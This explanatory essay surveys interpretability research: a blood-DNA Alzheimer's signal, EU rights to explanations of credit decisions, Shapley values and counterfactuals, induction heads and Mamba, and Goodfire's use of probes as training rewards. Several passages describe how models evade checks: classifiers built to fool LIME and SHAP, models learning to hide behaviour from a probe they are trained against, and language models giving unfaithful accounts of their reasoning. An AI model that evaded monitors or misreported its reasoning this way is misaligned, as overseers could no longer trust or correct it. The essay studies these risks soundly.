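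Validation in larger groups was under way when the report appeared. Prima Mente is also using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 UK sites, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. GEN reports that Pleiades detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89% success rate, and 97% when combined with protein measurements. These figures are for the large model, not the length classifier, so they do not confirm the new signal. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, covers the model's general performance on DNA but not the Alzheimer's finding.

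Doctors also have other blood tests, such as PrecivityAD2, which measures amyloid and tau proteins. *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer’s disease* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the test identifies the amyloid plaques associated with the disease with over 90% accuracy. Researchers at the university co-founded the test's maker. This accuracy is not directly comparable with an AUC for diagnosing the disease. Still, to be useful in diagnosis, fragment length would have to add information to such tests or be cheaper to measure.

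### Why discovery needs less than a full explanation

Chess and biology are favourable cases for research on internals because one good idea is enough. Schut and colleagues could discard more than 98% of their candidate concepts without harm, even if some were real. In a safety audit, by contrast, discarding a real sign of deception could lead the auditor to approve a dangerous model.

The people being taught were also experts who could work with very little explanation. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and they describe the shared idea only tentatively. A grandmaster can still get an idea from a few positions and AlphaZero's moves, but a person refused a loan could do little with a set of similar cases.

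The claims can also be tested without settling how the network works. AlphaZero's preferred moves are strong whether or not it uses the direction that Schut and colleagues found. If it doesn't, they have misdescribed AlphaZero, but a grandmaster may still have learned something useful. Similarly, researchers can test whether fragment length distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from other people, even if gradient attribution overestimated how much Pleiades relies on it.

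A faithful explanation can also lead to a false conclusion about the world. Pleiades may use fragment length, but the lengths may differ because of how clinics collected the samples. For example, if patients' blood stood longer before processing, cells could burst in the tube and release DNA of different lengths, and the classifier would then be detecting the delay.

Goodfire acknowledges that studying the model cannot rule this out. As a precaution, the researchers replaced each person's measurements with ranks across regions, which removes distortions that affect all regions equally but not those that affect some more than others. They also tested people from a second study, where the same collection problem would have had to recur. On data from Parkinson's patients, the combined classifier scored 0.51, which suggests that it does not detect just any neurodegenerative disease. But this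 is little evidence against collection problems specific to the Alzheimer's samples. A much stronger test would be a larger study in which staff handled blood from patients and controls identically, without knowing which was which.

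## Explaining a credit decision to the person it concerns

Someone who is refused credit usually needs to know why, because otherwise they cannot correct wrong data, object to the decision or improve their next application. EU law gives them a right to an explanation, and much of its meaning comes from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. In 2019 the court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR, the EU's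 data protection law. The agency had explained that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

The ruling became final, but CK received nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this information.

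The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The agency had sent CK a score showing very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal apparently rated her unable to pay €10 a month. If so, the explanation was unfaithful, because it described a calculation that had not produced the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered the Vienna court's questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). It held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and show her which of her data the agency used. The agency must provide this explanation even if the calculation is complicated. If the real profile differed from the one the agency had sent her, it must explain how it arrived at the real one.

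The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The CJEU derived this from the purpose of the right to an explanation, which is to help people use their GDPR right to contest decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. They can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a much simpler explanation, which would tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

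The judges also ruled that an agency that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. They found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. They did not decide whether CK should get her contract or exactly what the agency must tell her. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court must settle the dispute.

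### What followed in Austria

Twelve days later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It warned that a general description of their methods would probably not be enough, and that an answer must address the individual's own case. It said it would apply the judgment immediately and could fine agencies that ignored it.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can use the right. A man had asked a credit agency for an explanation in 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. A lower court ruled in his favour because such scores are generally decisive for the agency's customers. In June 2026 the higher court overturned that ruling because the possibility of harm is not enough, and the lower court had not established that anyone had actually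 made a decision about him based on the score.

Under an earlier CJEU judgment about the German agency SCHUFA, a score can itself count as a decision if another company relies on it heavily. But the applicant may then have to find out what the other company did with the score. If a website denies a customer payment by invoice without telling them, they may not even know that anyone looked up their score.

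### The right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Under the current text of *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The system must be listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, notes. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

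Article 86 covers some cases that the GDPR leaves out. The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 requires only that someone made the decision on the basis of the system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer considers a score and then decides. The person asks the lender for an explanation, not the company that built the system, so a lender may have to explain a model it bought and does not understand well.

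Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first wherever it covers the case. CK would therefore probably still rely on the GDPR.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies to credit decisions. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment kept August 2026 as the general starting date but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the same date given before the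 amendment in a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, and that Article 86 covers no systems before then.

For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this lets a private lender keep an old scoring model unchanged and never have to explain its decisions under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply.

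Article 86 also excludes some systems permanently. The law firm Steptoe lists safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. EU and national law can add exceptions. The article sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't require the lender to explain a decision unless asked. BEUC wants official guidelines that would encourage lenders to explain decisions without being asked and make them give reasons promptly when they refuse to explain. It also wants explanations to contain enough information for people to recognise a breach of the Act and complain about it.

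### Shapley values and counterfactuals

Neither law specifies how a lender should find the reason if its model is complicated. Two common tools are feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the score, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different outcome.

Suppose a lender approves applications that score at least 50. The score is

$$f = 50 + 20 \times \text{income} - 4 \times \text{loan} - \text{penalty},$$

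with monthly income and loan size in thousands of euros. The penalty for a missed payment is 10 points if the applicant earns at least €2,500 a month and 20 points if not. Anna earns €2,000, has missed one payment and wants to borrow €10,000. Her score is 50 + 40 − 40 − 20 = 30, so the lender refuses.

To attribute this result to Anna's data, the lender needs someone to compare her with. Ben wants the same loan, but he earns €3,000 and has missed no payments, so he scores 70. Reducing his income to Anna's takes 20 points off his score, and adding her missed payment then takes off another 20. In the other order, the missed payment takes off only 10, because Ben's income is still high, and the lower income takes off 30. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages each factor's effect over all orders. Here that is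 −25 points for income and −15 for the missed payment.

In general, let $v(S)$ be the score when the features in the set $S$ have Anna's values and the rest have Ben's. With $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The values always add up to the difference in score, here −40. SHAP, a widely used tool that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values and usually averages over many comparison people.

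The choice of comparison matters a great deal. Clara also scores 70, but she earns €2,000, has missed no payments and wants only €5,000. These are the results for Anna:

| | Shapley value compared with Ben | Shapley value compared with Clara | Change that would be enough on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −25 | 0 | €2,500 instead of €2,000 |
| Missed payment | −15 | −20 | None instead of one |
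| Loan size | 0 | −20 | €5,000 instead of €10,000 |

Anna's low income is the main reason for the refusal when her application is compared with Ben's, but it plays no part when her application is compared with Clara's. Both calculations are correct, but a lender that reports one without naming the comparison gives Anna little useful information.

The last column gives counterfactual explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box. They look for the smallest sufficient change, which in Anna's case means finding an application $x'$ that minimises

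$$d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 50,$$

where $x$ is her actual application and $d$ measures how different the two are. Someone has to decide how to compare €500 more income with €5,000 less credit, so the lender has some freedom over which reason it reports.

Counterfactuals match what the judges suggested for CK and are easy to understand, and anyone with access to the model can check one by running the model again. But a true counterfactual can leave out the part of the decision that most deserves a challenge. "With no missed payment, we would have approved you" could be accurate even if the lender would also have approved Anna at a different address or with a different name. Counterfactuals are also not always useful as advice, because Anna can't undo a missed payment, and by the time her income rises the lender may be using another model.

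### How attributions can mislead

The table also shows a deeper problem with attribution. Asking for a smaller loan is the one change Anna could make today, yet loan size has a Shapley value of zero when she is compared with Ben, only because he asked for the same amount.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that this kind of failure is general. Their result covers methods whose values add up to the difference in output, provided that adding two models together also adds their values. Both SHAP and integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, meet these conditions. For models as flexible as neural networks, such values can be no better than random guessing at answering questions like whether a slightly higher income would raise the score, though the theorem doesn't show that the methods fail on every model. Bilodeau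 and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it, as in the last column of the table.

Different attribution methods also give different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six methods to the same predictions and found that the methods often differed on which features mattered most. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into this problem at work and usually resolved it with rules of thumb or personal preference.

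A dishonest lender could exploit these weaknesses. SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, run the model on artificial mixtures of data, such as Ben's income with Anna's missed payment. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that recognise such mixtures and treat them differently from real cases. One classifier decided real applications in a German credit dataset by gender alone, but the tools often named a harmless feature as the most important. The lender may not need a special classifier. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) changed the apparent importance of features through ordinary choices about data, such as grouping ages into bands.

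Researchers studying image classifiers had seen early on that an explanation can look right without depending on the model. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most for a classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that shows what the network has learned should then change drastically. Some methods passed this test, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. They mostly traced the edges in the picture, as a simple edge detector would. A clear outline of a bird in such a map came mainly from the photograph, so it was weak evidence that the network recognised birds. Heap and colleagues later found that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features even from transformers with random weights, which is a similar warning.

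### Whether explanations improve decisions

Experiments with language models suggest that people often respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its quality, which makes flawed explanations more harmful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked participants how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

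*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies by Atf and Lewis, found a moderate positive relationship between explainability and trust. Greater trust is beneficial only if the system deserves it, which the correlation cannot show.

Evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the person and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference. Results varied a lot between tasks, but the average does not support the idea that explanations generally help people decide when to overrule a system.

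A randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly. 457 clinicians used written cases and X-rays to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The explanations of the model's output were images highlighting the areas that had supposedly influenced it. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| Model's predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
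|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations for the biased model could have alerted the clinicians to the bias, but most of the harm remained, and the improvement of about two points was not statistically significant.

Some trials have found clear benefits. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave heat maps to factory workers inspecting electronic products and to radiologists examining chest X-rays. Compared with showing only the model's prediction, the heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person check the model's answer, which plausibly accounts for why results differ so much. A factory worker can check a highlighted spot for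 a defect, but a loan officer who learns that income contributed −25 points still can't check whether Anna will repay.

All of these studies concern people who use a system's output to make a judgement, but Anna is not deciding whether to rely on the lender's model. An explanation helps her if it reveals a mistake in her data or gives her grounds for a successful challenge, and none of these experiments measured that. She can easily check whether she missed a payment, but not whether that was why the lender refused her.

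### What studying internals could add

In CK's case, the obstacle seems to have been secrecy rather than complexity. The expert thought a formula, a set of values and some ranges would describe her score. Nobody needed to discover a hidden mechanism, and the same is true of many credit models with a few dozen inputs. An auditor who suspects that a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity can change the postcodes and run the model again.

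Internals become more relevant when a lender gives a language model complicated input, such as bank statements or a letter from the applicant, because there are too many possible changes to the input to test them all. Asking the model for its reason is unreliable, since it may describe a calculation it never made, as Haiku did when it explained its sum.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked language models to choose job candidates from applications that were identical except for the race and gender they suggested. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates for different groups differed by up to 12 percentage points. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably solve this. Karvonen and Marks then found directions in the activations that correlated with race and gender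 and neutralised them, which usually reduced the difference to less than one point. They had found the bias without this internal method, by changing the names on the applications.

A circuit would be a poor explanation to send to an applicant, since the CJEU has ruled out detailed descriptions of every step even for simpler systems. But under the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets, a data protection authority or court can receive material that the applicant never sees, and it could use this to check the short reason given to the applicant.

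Suppose the lender's model reads bank statements, and the lender tells Anna that a missed payment led to the refusal. An auditor could look for the model's representation of missed payments, suppress it and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. The auditor could do the same for a representation of her neighbourhood or national origin. This would test whether the stated reason reflects how the model made its decision, but the explanation Anna receives would still be a single sentence.

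Such a check could expose a false reason, but it would be weaker evidence that a reason is complete, because the information might also be stored in a part of the model the auditor did not examine, and circuit tracing often gives no clear account. The check is too unreliable to clear a lender of discrimination across thousands of refusals, though it might help in a disputed case where the auditor already suspects something specific.

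### Models that are readable from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should use interpretable models so that they don't need a separate explanation. In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. A simple explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

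Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are less accurate. On data with meaningful columns, such as income and payment history, many different models often perform about equally well, and she expects some of them to be simple. Her best-known example is a 2018 competition in which FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, asked teams to build a black box for a set of loan data and then explain it. Rudin's team instead built a model that combined small groups of factors into partial scores a person could inspect, and it was about as accurate as the best black boxes the team could build.

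A lender that uses a readable model must still write an explanation, because sending Anna the formula for her score would not satisfy the CJEU's test. But the lender can derive the explanation from the actual calculation, and an auditor can check it with a pocket calculator. Rudin points out that companies have less reason to offer such models, because it is harder to charge for a formula that anyone can copy. Applicants, meanwhile, bear much of the harm from a black box's mistakes.

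People who can see how a model works may still judge its output poorly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But they did not follow those estimates more when doing so would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. These findings matter more for a loan officer using a model than for an applicant contesting its result.

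The more basic objection is that readable models don't suit every task. Unlike income, a single pixel or word fragment means nothing on its own, so a short formula over such inputs would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin and her colleagues have tried to extend the approach to images with networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a known bird species. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgment, so even here someone may have to study the internals to know what a comparison means. For language, readable models still require far more compute, as Gao and colleagues found with their weight-sparse transformers. A lender with a table of incomes and payment records doesn't need that extra compute, and would have to justify using a black box by showing that it predicts repayment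 substantially better.

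## Induction heads and the use of findings about internals to build better models

Findings about internals can also help engineers build better models, even if they never give a loan applicant a usable explanation. One well-known finding that might help is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers at Anthropic first described it in 2021, in small transformers that had attention heads but no neurons.

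### Copying what came next last time

Suppose a text reads "Captain Nemo greeted the crew. Captain", with each word as one token. Two heads in different layers make "Nemo" the likely next word:

1. The first head attends from every token to the one before it and records what that token was. The position of "Nemo" now also carries the information "preceded by Captain".
2. At the second "Captain", the induction head looks for a position marked "preceded by Captain". It finds "Nemo", copies it and raises its score.

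The second head uses the first head's output, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this mechanism. The rule works for any tokens, even in random sequences that were not in the training data.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt without any change to its weights. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured this ability by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same period. (A nat is a unit of loss. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the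 right token about 1.5 times as much probability.) One-layer models did not form induction heads and developed little of the ability.

The models' predictions changed as one would expect. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursley" once the name had occurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

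Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\, k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1. This change makes the first head unnecessary. One-layer models could now learn from their context, and deeper models did so earlier in training. In small models without neurons, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the ability to learn from context.

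For large models, the researchers had no removal experiments and relied mainly on evidence that the heads and the ability developed at the same time, sometimes with only 15 saved copies of a model. They acknowledge that a third development, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both.

Induction heads still matter for copying patterns in newer models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

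### Which heads learn a task from examples

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", it should answer "late". An induction head that only copies cannot produce this answer, because "late" is not in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced a head's output with its average. If this made the right answer more likely, the head had supplied information about the task.

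In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Earlier researchers who removed induction heads had therefore also removed some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads still hurt accuracy.

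The order was reversed on the measure from 2022. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two papers therefore comes from the papers' use of one name for two abilities.

Induction heads may still help few-shot learning to develop. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads, and no heads had changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt only conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads. Researchers could test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

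### From induction heads to H3 and Mamba

Attention is expensive for long texts because each token is compared with all earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size and updating it at every token:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current input and $h_t$ the summary. In 2022 these models still predicted text less well than transformers.

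In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tasks to look for the missing ability. They chose them because Olsson and colleagues had linked such tasks to in-context learning. In the induction task, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, the model is given pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must answer "2" when "a" appears again.

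Existing state space models did poorly, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer, H3, that could do both tasks. It has a short-term memory for the last few tokens and a long-term memory. When "2" arrives, the layer multiplies it by a signal from the short-term memory, so "2" enters the long-term memory only if "a" came just before. A second multiplication releases "2" only when the current token is "a". These two steps closely resemble what the two attention heads do.

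The last column below gives perplexity on web text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
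| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, which supports the diagnosis that recall was missing. But the tasks are an imperfect guide to performance on real text, since S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both and still predicted text less well. The last two rows also limit how much of the improvement can be credited to H3's particular design. Gated State Spaces had failed both tasks, but it came within 0.2 of H3 when both models included two attention layers, which can do the recalling.

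Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, went further. Earlier state space models treat every token by the same rule, so they cannot choose what to remember. In Mamba, the rule depends on the token. If the summary were a single number, the update would be

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t.$$

For an important token, the model can set $a_t = 0$ and $b_t = 1$, which replaces the old content. For filler, it can set $a_t = 1$ and $b_t = 0$, which leaves the memory unchanged. Gu and Dao motivated this mechanism with the induction task and a second task that required copying only the relevant tokens. They report that Mamba solved such tasks on sequences of over a million tokens. On ordinary text, a version with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. However, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation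 Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges.

Research on induction heads gave these designers a test that took little compute and an idea of what to fix, but most of the parts came from elsewhere. H3's multiplications came from linear attention, an existing form of attention that takes less compute, and both designs owe much of their speed to algorithms written for particular hardware. The finding could be useful without being entirely right. Gu and Dao cite the hypothesis that induction heads explain most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt later disputed this for few-shot learning, but recalling earlier tokens remained a good thing to test.

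The developers of Hyena, a successor to H3, gave more generous credit. They wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers, including the studies of induction heads and grokking. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this acknowledgement. It is evidence of influence, but it cannot show how long others would have taken to find the same design.

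### Using internals during training

While H3 and Mamba drew on a published finding about other networks, Goodfire wants to use a model's own internals during its training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, who co-wrote the AlphaZero studies, describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and try again. The approach he calls intentional design would let developers see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

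His illustration is a text that solves mathematics problems in the language of a pirate. A model trained on it improves at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder and computes a score for each feature,

$$c_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t),$$

where $f_{i,t}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which indicates how a change in the activation there would affect the error. Features with large scores are those that training on this text would affect most. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. McGrath says that other algorithms succeed, but the essay does not explain them.

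Goodfire announced this agenda along with a $150 million funding round, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Its first detailed demonstration addresses hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT answer questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the claims by searching the web. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. Two probes find claims and estimate whether they are false. When they flag a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it, and two other probes score the retraction or correction. These scores serve as the rewards for reinforcement learning.

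The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this did not come from a change in what the model writes unaided:

| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections kept outside the text | 31% |
| Original model, with probes and corrections inserted as it writes | Roughly 31% |
| Trained model, with the best of 32 candidate corrections inserted as it writes | 58% |

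Inserting corrections helps partly because the model then avoids building on its earlier mistakes. The original model gets much of this benefit without reinforcement learning. The probes detected only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model properly fixed or retracted 58% of those, so it directly resolved about a third of the total.

The clearest advantage is cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost $3,818, compared with about $344,000 using Gemini with web search. With 256 candidate corrections, the probes also chose better ones than Gemma did when prompted to grade its own, by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about its mistakes that its grades do not reflect.

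Training did little harm elsewhere. The model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, and most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the probes could have learned some of its errors without the evaluation revealing them. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

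### Whether training on a detector defeats it

Many safety researchers object to this kind of training. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, calls it an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique". If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects something bad, the model may learn to do the same thing in a form the probe does not detect.

For example, suppose bad behaviour depends on the sum of two numbers in an activation, and a probe reads only the first. The activation (2, 0) has a sum of 2 and a probe score of 2. If training changes it to (0, 2), the probe score falls to 0, but the sum and the behaviour stay the same. Gradient descent can easily find this change when gradients are passed back through the probe.

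Prasad and colleagues prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which is given the text that the model in training writes. The reward then depends only on the text, so the model can't increase it just by rearranging its own activations. The model could still learn to write false corrections that the probes score highly. But corrections improved during training according to Gemini's checks, and the probes selected good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's.

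This is good evidence for one behaviour over 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training could change the result. Goodfire's shorter account, *Features as Rewards*, calls it "only a first data point". Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity remained detectable after training on preferences between pairs of answers, but not after supervised fine-tuning. The student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) used a probe that identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a model with 0.5 billion weights. The model's performance collapsed when the probe was added to the reward.

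A frozen copy does not protect the other method McGrath describes, choosing which parts of a gradient to apply. A commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues that this method avoids the problem only if researchers can identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure moves into the parts they do not understand.

Even if the probe still works after training, using internals to train a model could also make them less reliable as the final check that safety researchers want, just as an exam is a worse test of students who have already seen the questions. McGrath proposes using some techniques for training and others for testing.

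*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends experiments of this kind as ordinary safety research. Its author is unsure whether using the methods in leading models would do more good than harm, and thinks research is needed to find out. One critic replies that the objection is to Goodfire's plans to sell such methods to leading AI companies, not to research. The two positions are compatible, since an experiment on Gemma can test whether a detector survives training, and doing so doesn't weaken the checks on a model that millions of people use.

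### A physics of training

Research on internals mostly examines particular networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued that a more general theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would use the network's design, the data, the task and the learning rule to predict how training proceeds and what it produces. Like the physics of gases, it would describe averages and totals instead of each individual part.

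They point to regularities that hold across many networks. Scaling laws describe how error falls as developers increase model size, data and computation. Some settings that work for a small model carry over to a large one if engineers rescale them correctly. Different models also tend to develop similar representations, as the universality hypothesis predicts.

Another regularity, called the edge of stability, concerns the size of each training step. Take a single weight $w$ with error $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$, where $s$ measures how sharply the error curves. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weight to

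$$w - \eta s w = (1 - \eta s)\,w.$$

If the sharpness $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots zero by more than the previous error, and the weight grows without limit. At a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, the threshold is 200. In many real networks, the sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and hovers there while the error continues to fall.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect the two to help each other. Induction heads are an example. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer and proves that its training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the formation of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to form grows with the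 square of the context length. Researchers studying internals had already identified the mechanism, and the theory explains when it appears, at least in a simple case.

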